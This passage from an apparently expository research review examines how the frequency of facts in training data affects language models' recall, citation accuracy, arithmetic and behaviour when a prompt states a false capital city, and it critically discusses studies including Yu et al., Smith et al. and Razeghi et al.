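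The shorter tests may also have been easier than they look. According to the 2025 version of the paper, the first half of the questions were about listed pairs and the second half were about foils. A model could therefore do well by answering "yes" until the halfway point and "no" after it. This could partly hide an effect of nonsense strings or repetition.

### Later questions and longer prompts

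In the large experiment, GPT-4.1 became less accurate as the test went on because it accepted more foils. It recognised nearly all the listed pairs throughout. Each question made the prompt longer, so the design can't separate the effect of a question's position from that of prompt length.

The added text also wasn't neutral, because the questions contained names from the list. Asking whether the trolk is in the venna puts the two names together in the prompt for the first time, even if the correct answer is "new". Because the test covered every listed fact, a name with a fan of 20 appeared in far more questions than a name with a fan of 1. The questions could therefore have caused part of the growth in false recognition. Asking each question in a fresh copy of the prompt would remove both problems.

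*Mixing Mechanisms (2025)* offers some evidence that length alone is not the main cause. In a study of how models link things mentioned in a prompt, the researchers padded short prompts with sentences that named nothing relevant. The padding changed the model's internal behaviour slightly, but the number of things it had to link mattered much more. The task was different and the model, Gemma 2 2B, was small, but the result still suggests that adding names to a prompt does more harm than adding other text.

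### When the correct answer suffers too

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Interference Gap*, tested 112 people and three retrieval systems, which search a collection of texts for passages to put in a language model's prompt. The texts described people in locations, much as in Anderson's experiments. Each query to the retrieval systems was a person's name, and the result counted as correct if the intended sentence came first.

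Dense Passage Retrieval, which turns each passage into a list of numbers and looks for the closest match, found the right sentence 94.1% of the time at a fan of 1, 58.2% at a fan of 4 and 44.7% at a fan of 8. People, who had to recognise complete sentences, went from 91.2% at a fan of 1 to 71.8% at a fan of 4. Guo and colleagues summarise such declines with a formula similar to ACT-R's:

d′ at a given fan = d′ at a fan of 1 − slope · ln(fan)

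The paper reports a slope of 0.41 for people and 0.67 for Dense Passage Retrieval. HippoRAG, which links names in a network loosely inspired by the brain's hippocampus, had a slope of 0.44, too close to the human slope to count as different. But these slopes are hard to interpret, because the d′ values reported for people, 2.84 at a fan of 1 and 1.67 at a fan of 4, imply a slope of about 0.84, twice the reported one. The raw percentages are therefore safer to rely on.

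Correct retrieval fell here, while GPT-4.1 kept recognising listed pairs. The wording of the question probably explains much of the difference. "Is the trolk in the morv?" contains both names, so only one fact matches it completely, whereas a query that contains only "trolk" matches every fact about the trolk equally well. With four such facts, we would expect a system to rank the intended one first about a quarter of the time. Dense Passage Retrieval did much better than that, so something else must have distinguished the intended sentence from the others. A drop in this test can still come from an ambiguous query as well as from poor memory.

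Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, used order to make the question unambiguous. Their prompts assigned up to 300 values in turn to each of 46 categories. Visual art, for example, was assigned "impressionism" and later "baroque". They then asked 39 language models for either the first or the latest value. With three values per category, the models got about 94% right on both questions. With 300, they got 25% right for the first value and only 3% for the latest. Some models did far better, and OpenAI's o1 and o3 still gave the first value correctly every time.

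When the models were wrong, they usually gave no value or another value from the same category, and they invented a value in fewer than 1% of their errors. So they could often still place "baroque" in visual art, but not recall when it had been assigned. A recognition test would have counted that as correct, since "baroque" was on the list. Recognition of listed pairs can therefore stay steady even when recall of a particular pair is very poor.

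GPT-4.1 is no longer a leading model, and newer ones may make fewer of these mistakes. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten memory tasks to nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and all nine models came close to perfect scores. One task was to judge whether a word had appeared before, but it used single words, so a model couldn't be misled by a new combination of old parts.

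*Slot Machines (2026)* comes closer to the difficulty of high-fan names. Its prompts required a model to attach information about two entities to the same token. Even large models such as DeepSeek-R1 often failed, although most were nearly perfect on easier versions. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently. A name with a fan of 20 might cause similar but greater difficulty, since a model has to link it to 20 partners. However, the prompts required only two links per token, which is too few to show how newer models would handle 20.

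## Recalling facts and solving sums when the prompt gives no answer

GPT-4.1 could recognise invented pairings only because they were in its prompt. When a prompt asks a question and contains nothing to copy, the content of the answer has to come from the weights. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) tested this case by asking 38 models for scholarly references and checking more than 8,900 of the references they gave. Larger models gave better references, and most models did better on topics with more published papers. It is harder to show that they did better on these topics because the papers appeared more often in their training data.

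### Ten references on each topic

Each prompt named one of 24 topics and asked for ten references, without giving any titles or authors. The topics ranged from energy, with 8.6 million works in the scholarly database OpenAlex, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. The researchers had no access to the models' training data, so they used these counts as a proxy for how often each topic appeared in it.

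SourceVerify, an automated service, looked up each reference and compared its title, authors, year, venue and identifier with real records. Matching details raised the score and contradictions lowered it. A language model then scored the reference's relevance, and the product of the two scores was its quality, between 0 and 1. Smith co-founded SourceVerify, so his co-authors checked it against human reviewers' ratings, excluding his own. SourceVerify never passed a reference that the reviewers considered fake, but it failed some real ones that contained errors.

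The main analysis covers 16 dense models, meaning models that use all their weights for every token, with between 1 and 405 billion weights. The fitted curve is

quality = σ(1.48 · log₁₀ P + 0.46 · log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here P is the number of weights in billions, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. For a model with 405 billion weights and the topic of climate change (1.2 million works), the sum in brackets is 3.86 + 2.80 − 5.19 = 1.47, which gives a quality of 0.81. The curve predicts the following for three model sizes:

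| Weights | Climate change (1.2 million works) | School dropout prevention in rural areas (32 works) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 |

A tenfold increase in works adds 0.46 to the sum, while a tenfold increase in weights adds 1.48. A model therefore has to be about twice as large to do equally well on a topic with a tenth as many works.

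The curve explains 60% of the variance across the 384 combinations of model and topic. Model size alone explains 42%, and topic frequency adds 18 percentage points. Training methods probably account for part of the rest, since Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.32 on average, while Qwen3 8B, a model of the same size, scored only 0.05.

Smith and colleagues also report that the explained share rises to between 74 and 94% within single model families. But each family contains only three to six models, and a line through three points often fits well by chance. The body of the paper also seems to give these figures for fits to model size alone.

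The largest model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion weights and scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that a dense model would need about 50 trillion weights to reach 0.90 on the rarer topic, although their published coefficients give about 33 trillion. Both figures are extrapolations far beyond the models used to fit the curve. Across all 24 topics, DeepSeek V4 Pro's quality had almost no correlation with topic frequency (0.02, against a median of 0.55 for all 38 models). Smith and colleagues attribute this to a ceiling effect, because the model got nearly everything right. The low score on rural school dropout may therefore reflect that particular topic and its sample of ten references more than a general weakness on rare topics.

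### Signal and noise

Smith and colleagues explain the curve with superposition, the idea that a network stores more facts than it has dimensions. Suppose each fact is a direction in a space with N dimensions. If there are more facts than dimensions, some directions must overlap, and retrieving one fact also picks up a little of the others. The typical overlap between two random directions is about 1/√N, or 0.1 for 100 dimensions and 0.01 for 10,000.

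In this account, a model recalls a fact when the fact's signal is stronger than that overlap. The signal grows with the fact's frequency in training. A model could retrieve a fact with a signal of 0.05 in the larger space but not in the smaller one. Larger models therefore recall rarer facts, and a model that shrinks loses its rarest facts first.

The data fit this account, but almost any theory in which size and exposure both improve recall between a floor and a ceiling would predict a similar curve. Smith and colleagues chose the sigmoid because it is convenient and bounded, and did not derive it from superposition. The account also assumes three power laws, including one between a fact's frequency and its signal, and the experiment can't test them separately.

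Frequency also affects the errors of small models. Eight of the nine political science references from Llama 3.2 1B were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B used only 62 different first-author surnames in 236 references, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics. A common surname is a likely continuation even when the model has no particular paper to recall.

### More exposure or more right answers?

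A broad topic also makes the task easier. A model asked about climate change can list the ten papers it knows best out of 1.2 million, but one asked about rural school dropout has only 32 to choose from. Even someone who knew only a small share of all papers, and was equally likely to know any of them, would do better on climate change. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their count does not separate how often each fact appears in a model's training data from how many facts are available.

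The citation counts of correctly recalled papers are a more direct test. If frequency matters, small models should recall only famous papers, while larger models should also recall obscure ones. The median paper that Llama 3.1 8B recalled had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for Llama 3.1 405B. Across ten models, the rank correlation between model size and the median citation count of recalled papers was −0.79.

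This supports the frequency explanation, but the medians pool all topics. If a larger model succeeds on more narrow topics, where even the leading papers have few citations, its median will fall for that reason alone. Asking for the author and year of specific papers would be a cleaner test, because each question would have one right answer. Trivia questions also have one right answer, and Kandpal and colleagues still found that accuracy rose with the number of matching documents.

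### Stored facts that a model can't reach

A model that gives a wrong answer may still have the fact in its weights. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested storage and recall separately in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave a model the part of the article that comes before the answer and asked it to finish the sentence or answer a question. To test recall, they asked about the same fact without the article, for example which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club (Oasis).

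GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98% of the facts by this measure, but failed to recall 25 to 33% of them unless they could reason before answering. For the strongest models, the gap between popular and less popular facts was only a few percentage points in storage but often more than 25 points in recall. In these models, a fact's frequency may therefore affect recall more than storage.

The test for recall was stricter than the test for storage, though. A fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tasks, but as recalled only if the model answered all four questions correctly, including two reversed questions that asked for the subject. That difference alone would make recall look worse. The article text may also help a model guess, although the researchers tried to exclude guessable facts.

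When models reasoned before answering, they recalled 40 to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar gain from reinforcement learning that rewards a model's own occasional correct answers and adds no new facts. Reasoning may help less consistently with scholarly references. In Smith and colleagues' data, it raised Qwen3 8B's score from 0.05 to 0.11 but lowered the scores of the 14B and 32B versions.

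### Sums with common and rare numbers

Arithmetic seems a good way to separate memory from reasoning, because someone who can multiply doesn't need to have seen a particular sum before. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Numerical Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with 6 billion weights, questions such as "What is 24 times 18?" They also counted how often each number appeared in its training data, the Pile. GPT-J was over 20 percentage points more accurate on sums with 24 than on sums with the rarer number 23. Even the rarest numbers in the test appeared millions of times in the data.

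They measured the effect of frequency as a gap:

gap = accuracy on the most common 10% − accuracy on the rarest 10%

The prompts contained 0 to 16 worked examples. These were other solved sums, which showed the format and the operation but not the answer. The table gives accuracy in per cent, followed by the gap in percentage points. The gap depends on how common a single number is for multiplication and addition, and on how often the number appears near the time unit for the conversions.

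| Worked examples | Multiplication | Addition | Minutes to seconds | Decades to years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 / 13.2 | 1.6 / 8.2 | 1.3 / 0.0 | 3.1 / 14.3 |
| 2 | 25.5 / 69.2 | 80.6 / 29.2 | 25.5 / 60.0 | 76.5 / 47.4 |
| 4 | 23.9 / 61.1 | 86.2 / 20.8 | 35.5 / 60.7 | 96.7 / 2.9 |
| 8 | 25.0 / 61.8 | 84.1 / 19.8 | 49.9 / 72.7 | 99.6 / 0.0 |
| 16 | 25.4 / 64.1 | 83.9 / 17.9 | 58.4 / 87.5 | 100.0 / 0.0 |

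Razeghi and colleagues conclude that the accuracy gap between common and rare numbers generally grows with more worked examples. This held for converting minutes to seconds, where accuracy improved mostly on common numbers. In multiplication and addition, the gap jumped with the first two examples but was smaller with 16 than with two. In converting decades to years, which only requires appending a zero, the gap vanished.

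Part of this pattern comes from how the gap is measured. The gap can't be large if a model gets almost nothing right or everything right. It can therefore grow or shrink with overall accuracy even if the influence of frequency stays the same. Measuring the gap in log-odds would have reduced this problem.

GPT-J may have stored some whole sums, such as "24 times 18 is 432". To check how much this mattered, the researchers removed the combinations of numbers that the model answered correctly more than 85% of the time. Accuracy on the remaining sums still rose with frequency, so stored sums can't explain the whole effect.

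But common numbers may also be easier to work with. Small numbers and round numbers like 10 and 50 are both common and easy to multiply. Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim and write that they may have missed such confounders. It would help to compare common and rare numbers that are equally hard for a model trained on balanced data, but nobody can identify those numbers without training such a model.

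### Later tests of arithmetic

*Pythia* (2023) repeated the test on a family of models trained on the same data, with copies saved throughout training. For each copy, the researchers counted only the numbers in the data it had been trained on so far. Frequency correlated with accuracy in the larger models but not the smallest. Because the models shared their data and design, those factors can't explain the difference. The smallest models may have been too inaccurate for an effect of frequency to be visible.

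In *Study of Pretraining Bias and Frequencies* (2023), a Virginia Tech thesis, the model performed better when the worked examples in the prompt used numbers that were common in the training data. Adding more examples helped the model overcome a bias from pre-training.

Razeghi and colleagues considered whether GPT-J could multiply but failed to recognise the rarer numbers, and thought this unlikely because it had seen all of them so often. Later work gives the idea more support. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025), Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues decoded the values of numbers from models' vectors for them with nearly perfect accuracy. The remaining imprecision explained a large part of the models' errors in simple arithmetic, and correcting the vectors reduced those errors. Frequency might act through this imprecision, if models learn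 more precise vectors for common numbers. The way a tokenizer splits numbers is another possible cause. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) cites work by Singh and Strouse, who found that the way numbers are split affects a frontier model's accuracy and produces systematic errors.

Two-digit sums are too easy for current models to show much of a gap, so researchers need harder problems. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) scores each word problem by adding up the base-10 logarithms of all the numbers in it. A question with the numbers 100 and 1,000 scores 2 + 3 = 5. Larger numbers are usually rarer, but they also have more digits and take more steps to calculate with, so a drop in accuracy at high scores would not show that rarity was the cause.

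### Distributional memorisation

If accuracy rises with frequency in both trivia and reasoning, the two could still depend on training data in different ways. In *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, Wang and colleagues compare the model's probabilities with the frequencies in its data. They first collect pairs of related phrases from questions and answers, and calculate P(answer phrase | question phrase) from document counts, as with Paris and France. Distributional memorisation is then

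rank correlation of log P(answer phrase | question phrase) in the data with log P(answer phrase | question) in the model

A value of 1 would mean that the model ranks the pairs in the same order as the data. Unlike counterfactual memorisation, this measure needs no retraining. But it is still a correlation, and a model could match the frequencies in its data without having stored any particular answer.

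Wang and colleagues applied the measure to Pythia models with between 13 million and 12 billion weights. For trivia questions, the correlation exceeded 0.35 with the best version of the measure and grew with model size. For questions from MMLU, a set of exam-style knowledge questions in 57 subjects, it exceeded 0.25 but fell as models grew. The correlation was not significant for translation or for GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. But in all four tasks, large enough models did better on questions whose phrase pairs were more common.

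Wang and colleagues conclude that factual questions rely more on memorisation and reasoning more on generalisation. The evidence for the claim about factual questions is stronger. They define generalisation as the opposite of memorisation, so any departure from the frequencies in the data, including random error, counts as generalisation. The Pythia models also solved fewer than 5% of the GSM8K maths problems, too few to show much about how successful reasoning works. OLMo models showed the same pattern but were no better at these problems.

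The researchers also estimated the influence of individual documents by calculating how a training step on each one would change the weights and whether that change would make the test answer more probable. Documents with both phrases of a pair had more influence than those with only the answer phrase, and the estimated influence on the largest models was greatest for trivia. This method comes closer to a causal test than a correlation does, but it relies on an approximation and on 50 randomly chosen documents per question.

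Finally, they had GPT-4o rewrite the task instructions in wording that was either more or less common in the training data. On trivia, OLMo 7B got 36.4% right with common wording and 29.8% with rare wording. On maths, rare wording did slightly better, by at most 1.6 percentage points. The rewritten instructions may also have differed in clarity, so common wording is only one possible reason for the higher score on trivia.

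### How common facts look inside a model

The linear formula that Merullo and colleagues fitted to the internal step from subject to object has the form

o ≈ W · s + b

Here s is the model's internal state for the subject, such as Miles Davis, and o is its state just before it names the object, the trumpet. The same matrix W and vector b must work for every musician. As a test, the researchers change s to make the model answer "guitar" instead, and record how often such edits succeed.

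In OLMo 7B, edits succeeded over 90% of the time once the subjects and objects of a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times on average. The threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo 1B. It didn't matter whether a relation reached the threshold early or late in training.

This is some evidence against the idea that common facts are just easier, because a relation such as country and capital has the same difficulty throughout training while its count keeps rising. The timing result also suggests that general improvement late in training isn't the main cause. But relations still differ in other ways, and only an experiment that controls the training data can rule out those differences. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) came closer to such an experiment in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* by training models from scratch on text selected to match a test's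 word frequencies.

A model can also recall facts without the linear pattern. OLMo 7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time after five worked examples, although the edits worked only 44% of the time. The star and constellation names had appeared together in the training data 21 times on average.

Merullo and colleagues then used the pattern to estimate training counts. A method fitted on OLMo estimated how often an object's name appeared in GPT-J's training data to within a factor of ten in 65% of cases, compared with 42% for a method that used only the model's answers and their probabilities. Single estimates can be far off: "Princess Diana" appears 27,094 times in the data, but the method estimated 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry. For pairs of names, the method was not reliably better than guessing the average, so it can't replace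 the pair counts that matter most for factual recall.

### Adding text before a memorised passage

Researchers often test verbatim memorisation by giving a model the start of a passage from its training data and checking whether it continues the passage word for word. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) asked whether other text in the prompt changes the result. They sampled 50,000 web passages and gave Llama 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Falcon 7B the first 32, 64 or 128 tokens of each. They put a related document, an unrelated document or nothing before these tokens. Unlike the documents in knowledge-conflict tests, these were not chosen to contradict the passage.

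A passage counted as extractable if the model gave the next 32 tokens a probability above about one in nine million. This requires an average probability of about 0.61 per token, so the threshold is stricter than it sounds.

Without added text, Llama could continue 116 passages from 32-token openings and 659 from 128-token openings. When a related document was added to the 32-token openings, Llama could still continue 88 of the 116 passages, lost 28 and gained 7, going by the reported totals and overlap. With 128-token openings, it kept 635, lost 24 and gained 37. The 32-token results for Llama fit Satvaty and colleagues' conclusion that added text suppresses more passages than it reveals. With 128-token openings, however, a related document revealed more passages than it suppressed in both Llama and OLMo.

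Most changes affected passages that were already close to the threshold. For example, Llama could continue the opening of Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn" only after a retrieved text that began with a question about a word for someone who loves silence. Putting the opening in a chat format had a much larger effect than any document, sharply reducing extraction in all three models.

An extractable passage may not be memorised. In one example, the prompt is a forum post about a computer game, cut off just after the post starts to repeat itself, so Falcon could copy the continuation from earlier in the prompt, as an induction head would. Removing passages whose continuation already appears in the prompt would separate such copying from recall.

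The study also didn't count how often each passage occurs in the training data, so it can't show whether the stable passages are the most common ones. One example suggests that repetition doesn't always keep a passage stable. A standard description of Yellow Pages search results appears in two of the paper's examples, from different web pages, and is probably common online. Llama gave the description's continuation a probability of about 6% with no added text, but practically zero when a retrieved question about plotting statistical factors came before it.

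## Naming a capital city after a false statement

Unlike the added documents in Satvaty and colleagues' study, a knowledge conflict gives the model a rival answer. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023), Qinan Yu, Jack Merullo and Ellie Pavlick told small language models that a country's capital was the capital of another country, then asked for the first country's capital. The models gave the true capital more often when the country was common in the training data, and when the false city was common. A replication from September 2026 found a clear effect of the country's frequency in 17 of 31 models, and showed that the wording of the question could change the results even more.

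### Every country with every other capital

A typical prompt starts with "The capital of Poland is London" and then asks "What is the capital of Poland?" Warsaw is the memorised answer and London is the in-context answer. Yu and colleagues let the model write a sentence and checked which of the two cities it contained. They combined 248 countries and territories with each other's capitals, which gave 62,992 prompts. That total equals 248 × 254 (the number of capitals plus six alternative names), so a few hundred prompts probably state the true capital, which is too few to change the results.

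Most of the models came from the Pythia family and had between 70 million and 2.8 billion weights. Pythia was trained on the Pile, so the researchers could count names directly by searching its 210 million documents for each country, each city, and each country together with a city. They also tested four GPT-2 models, for which the Pile counts could only approximate how often names appeared in the training text. They sorted the names into ten groups from rarest to most common, with about 25 countries or cities and 6,300 prompts in each. China and Beijing are among the most common pairs, and Guinea-Bissau and Bissau are among the rarest.

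Models gave a country's true capital more often when the country was more common. Whatever the country, they were also less likely to adopt a common false city like Beijing than a rare one like Palikir, the capital of Micronesia. As models grew larger, they gave more memorised answers, first for common countries and then for rarer ones. Smith and colleagues found a similar order for scholarly references.

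The 62,992 prompts provide less information than the same number of independent prompts would, because each country appears in about 250 of them and each frequency group has only about 25 countries.

The scoring also leaves a gap, because models sometimes name neither city. The paper states that models name one of the two at least 80% of the time, but Pythia-1.4B, the model it analyses most closely, did so for 69% of prompts, giving the false city for 26% and the true one for 43%. In about three quarters of the remaining cases, it repeated the country's name, as in "Antigua and Barbuda is the capital of Antigua and Barbuda".

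### Turning single attention heads up and down

Yu and colleagues then looked for the parts of the model that make each answer more likely. They focused on attention heads, which collect information from earlier tokens and add it to the model's internal state at the current token. Pythia-1.4B has 384 heads, 16 in each of its 24 layers. One head might attend to "Poland" and raise the probability of "Warsaw", while another copies "London" from the first sentence.

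The internal state is the sum of what all the components add to it, so it is possible to calculate how much each head directly favours one city over the other:

push towards London = h · W · (u_London − u_Warsaw)

Here h is the head's output, W is the set of weights that carries this output into the internal state, and u_London and u_Warsaw are the vectors the model uses to score each city as the next token. A negative result means the head favours Warsaw. The formula misses indirect effects, such as a head passing information to a later head.

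The researchers applied this method to 200 prompts, half of which had led the model to name the true capital and half the false one. They used the term "memory heads" for heads that consistently favoured the true capital and "in-context heads" for those that favoured the false one. They then multiplied the output of one head at a time by a factor. A factor of 1 changes nothing, 0 switches the head off, and a negative factor reverses its effect.

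Multiplying one memory head in layer 15 by −0.7 raised the share of in-context answers across all the prompts from 26% to 86.2% (88% in the paper's abstract) and cut memorised answers from 43% to 4%. Increasing memorised answers was harder. Amplifying the same head raised their share only to 50%, perhaps because other studies place much of a model's factual knowledge in its feed-forward layers, outside the attention heads. Amplifying the best in-context head raised in-context answers by only 12 percentage points.

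The memory head seems to deal with geography more than with truth in general. When the researchers decomposed its weights, many of the tokens it promoted were place names or nationalities, such as "Italy", "Naples" and "Athens". The same intervention failed on CounterFact, a set of facts from many domains, including which company developed a product. It reduced both memorised and in-context answers there and increased answers that were neither. Another head, in layer 11, had a similar effect on capitals, but its weights showed no clear geographic pattern.

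Reversing the memory head also changed how the model phrased its answers. Before the reversal, 7,961 answers began with "The capital of [country] is". Afterwards, 57,440 did, and 92% of those continued with the false city. The model may therefore have been copying the prompt's first sentence from its first word. Yu and colleagues suggest something similar but say it needs more testing.

### Why a common false city is harder to insert

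A common capital has a strong link to its own country, so "The capital of Poland is Beijing" conflicts with what the model has learned about both Poland and China. Palikir's link to Micronesia is much weaker, so a false statement that names Palikir hardly conflicts with what the model has learned about Micronesia. Without this difference, one might expect the opposite result, because models usually produce common names more readily, as small models did when inventing references.

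Yu and colleagues' counts fit this explanation. Models were also less likely to adopt a false city if it often appeared with its own country. However, cities that appear often also tend to appear often with their countries, so these counts can't show whether the frequency of the city or of the pair matters.

The memory head, which promotes geographic knowledge, offers a better test. After it was reversed, neither the false city's frequency nor the country's made a difference. Amplifying the in-context head left both effects in place and hardly helped with common false cities. This suggests that resistance to a common false city comes from geographic knowledge, since reversing the memory head shouldn't solve the problem if models simply had trouble copying common names. The result isn't conclusive, because the reversal left so few memorised answers that frequency had little room to show an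 effect.

An older experiment is also evidence against the idea that common names are generally hard to insert. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) trained Google's T5 model to answer questions using retrieved text, then replaced people's names in the passages they gave it. The more Wikipedia page views the false name had, the more often T5 gave it as the answer. This held for questions from the training set and for new questions with answers from that set, but not when the answers were also new.

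Exclusive links may explain the difference. Beijing is the capital of China and not of Poland, whereas a famous actor could be the answer to many questions. But T5 had different training and read whole passages, so other causes are possible. A direct test would compare capitals with cities that are equally common in the training data but aren't national capitals. If Beijing's link to China as the country's capital is the obstacle, models should adopt Shanghai more readily than Beijing at the same training frequency.

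### Heads that change roles

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that a memory head doesn't always promote memorised answers, because its role can change with the prompt. Adjusting a few such heads may therefore not be enough to control a model. Their dataset, now known as ParaConflict, covers capitals, official languages, athletes' sports, book authors, company founders and company headquarters. For each fact, it has one prompt with no false statement, one with a single false sentence, and one with a coherent passage that supports the false answer. Gemma 2B, a small Google model, gave the true capital 94.1% of the time with no false statement, 15.1% after a false sentence and 1.1% after a passage.

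Li and colleagues switched off Gemma's attention heads one at a time and picked the four whose removal most increased the probability of the false capital after a single sentence. After a passage, removing two of these four lowered that probability. For one head in layer 9, removal raised it by 0.13 after the single sentence and lowered it by 0.17 after the passage. Li and colleagues call the four context heads, but Yu and colleagues define a head whose removal raises the probability of the false capital as a memory head.

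Changes to several heads could also interfere with each other. After a coherent passage, the memorised answer had a probability of 0.03. Switching off the head with the largest individual effect raised it to 0.12, and switching off the top three raised it to 0.24. Switching off the top ten raised it only to 0.14, although each of the ten changes raised it on its own.

To explain this, Li and colleagues analyse a tiny model with two layers and one attention head in each. Training gives it two skills, recalling a fact about a subject and copying the token that followed an earlier cue. The second head handles both, so a prompt can trigger both at once. The model gives the memorised answer if

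exp(C₂) · C₄ > exp(C₁) · C₃

C₂ is how strongly the head attends to the subject (Poland), and C₄ is how strongly it then promotes the stored answer (Warsaw). C₁ and C₃ are the corresponding strengths for the false city in the prompt. Because C₁ and C₂ enter through an exponential, a fairly small change in either can flip the answer. Li and colleagues point out that these strengths depend partly on the number of training examples, which fits Yu and colleagues' finding that models keep to common facts. But Li and colleagues' proof doesn't vary how often individual facts occur.

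The tiny model also shows how a head can change roles. The first head marks where the cue appeared earlier, and the second uses that mark to find London. Without the first head, the second can no longer find London but can still find Poland, so it promotes Warsaw instead. Classing both as in-context heads and removing them together would therefore remove the memorised answer too.

Li and colleagues therefore run the model twice. They save the outputs of selected heads in the first run and add scaled copies of them back in during the second, so the corrections don't depend on how earlier changes have altered later heads. This way, Gemma gave the true capital after 93.0% of the coherent passages, compared with 83.2% when the changes were made in a single run. Li and colleagues used only four examples to select the heads, and heads selected on capitals also worked on the other five kinds of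 fact. So Yu and colleagues' failure on CounterFact doesn't mean that every such mechanism is limited to geography. Li and colleagues didn't test the Pythia models, so it's unknown whether the head in layer 15 would change roles after a longer passage.

### The replication on 31 models

Guilhem Fouilhé, Nicholas Asher and Philippe Muller repeated the capital test in *Memory vs. Context?*, using 47,299 prompts about 218 countries. They tested models with up to 32 billion weights from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral 3 families. For all the models, they used word counts from a mixture of web pages, Wikipedia and news as a proxy for frequency in the training data.

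A model counted as supporting the original result if the rank correlation between a country's frequency and the share of memorised answers was at least 0.3, and if that share was at least 5 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of countries than for the rarest tenth. Seventeen models met both conditions, including all the Pythia models except the smallest. Another seven showed a weaker trend in the same direction.

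| Model | Memorised answers, rarest tenth | Memorised answers, most common tenth | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 10.8% | 67.1% | 0.57 |
| Pythia-12B | 10.9% | 74.5% | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-4B Base | 2.0% | 65.9% | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-14B Base | 25.3% | 24.0% | −0.02 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.4% | 0.3% | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.4% | 9.3% | 0.07 |
| Ministral 3 14B Instruct | 62.6% | 93.4% | −0.04 |

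The last row shows how much a model's classification depends on the criterion. Ministral 3 14B Instruct counts as showing no effect because of its correlation, but it was 31 points more likely to give the true capital for the most common countries than for the rarest. Most of that difference is between the rarest tenth of countries and all the others.

Fouilhé and colleagues suggest two explanations for the absence of the effect in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. The models may have stored even rare capitals so firmly that frequency no longer matters, because they were trained on 36 trillion tokens, compared with 300 billion for Pythia. Alternatively, the word counts may be a poor match for Qwen's undisclosed training data.

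Neither explanation is enough by itself. The Qwen3 base models with up to 8 billion weights reportedly learned from the same number of tokens as the larger ones, and had correlations between 0.58 and 0.72. The amount of data could therefore explain the missing effect only together with model size. The proxy also worked well for these smaller models, so if all the models learned from similar text, it would be odd for it to fail only for the larger ones.

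A simpler explanation for Qwen3-14B is that it gave the false city almost every time, so its share of memorised answers could hardly vary with frequency. Qwen3-14B Base is a better counterexample because it gave the true capital in 21 to 32% of cases in every group and still showed no upward trend.

### Does the model know the capital at all?

A model can't name the correct capital after a false statement if it can't recall that capital at all. Fouilhé and colleagues therefore also asked for each fact without a false statement. Without the false statements, accuracy across all six kinds of fact in ParaConflict rose from 13% to 53% between the smallest and largest Pythia models, and reached 78% in the Ministral 3 base models. GPT-2 and the Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights named none of the book authors correctly, so when they repeated a false author from the prompt, it didn't replace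 an answer they could otherwise recall.

Capitals are a fairer test, because models with at least 1.4 billion weights got 85% or more of them right without a false statement. But Yu and colleagues don't break this baseline down by country frequency or describe removing the capitals a model got wrong. These errors are probably more common for countries that appear rarely in the training data, so some of the frequency effect may come from capitals the models never learned rather than from a weaker tendency to answer from memory. Restricting the analysis to capitals that each model got right in the baseline would remove this problem.

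The effect of model size is also less regular than it first appeared. Across the 31 models, larger ones gave more memorised answers, with a rank correlation of 0.48 for capitals. But Yu and colleagues' largest Pythia model, with 2.8 billion weights, resisted false capitals best. The next table gives the share of prompts for which each Pythia model assigned the false city a higher probability than the true one. In the last column, the prompt negated the false statement, as in "The capital of Poland is not London."

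| Pythia model | "is London" | "is not London" |
|---|---|---|
| 160M | 96% | 97% |
| 410M | 89% | 81% |
| 1B | 84% | 68% |
| 1.4B | 47% | 27% |
| 2.8B | 29% | 9% |
| 6.9B | 54% | 23% |
| 12B | 51% | 9% |

The smallest model preferred London just as often when the prompt ruled it out. It responded to the city's name rather than the sentence's meaning, so its in-context answers are evidence of copying more than of belief. The larger models did respond to the word "not".

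### Post-training, wording and filler text

Post-training, the later stages that turn a pre-trained model into an assistant or a reasoning model, had no consistent effect on the share of memorised answers. For capitals, it lowered the share by 10 percentage points on average in Qwen3. In Ministral 3, the share was 41 points higher in the Instruct versions than in the base models, and 14 points lower in the Reasoning versions. Results for individual models varied even more. For book authors, post-training lowered the share by 60 points in Qwen3-8B and raised it by 62 in Ministral 3 8B Instruct. All models received plain text without the chat format that assistants normally use, and could write only ten tokens, too few for reasoning models to reason.

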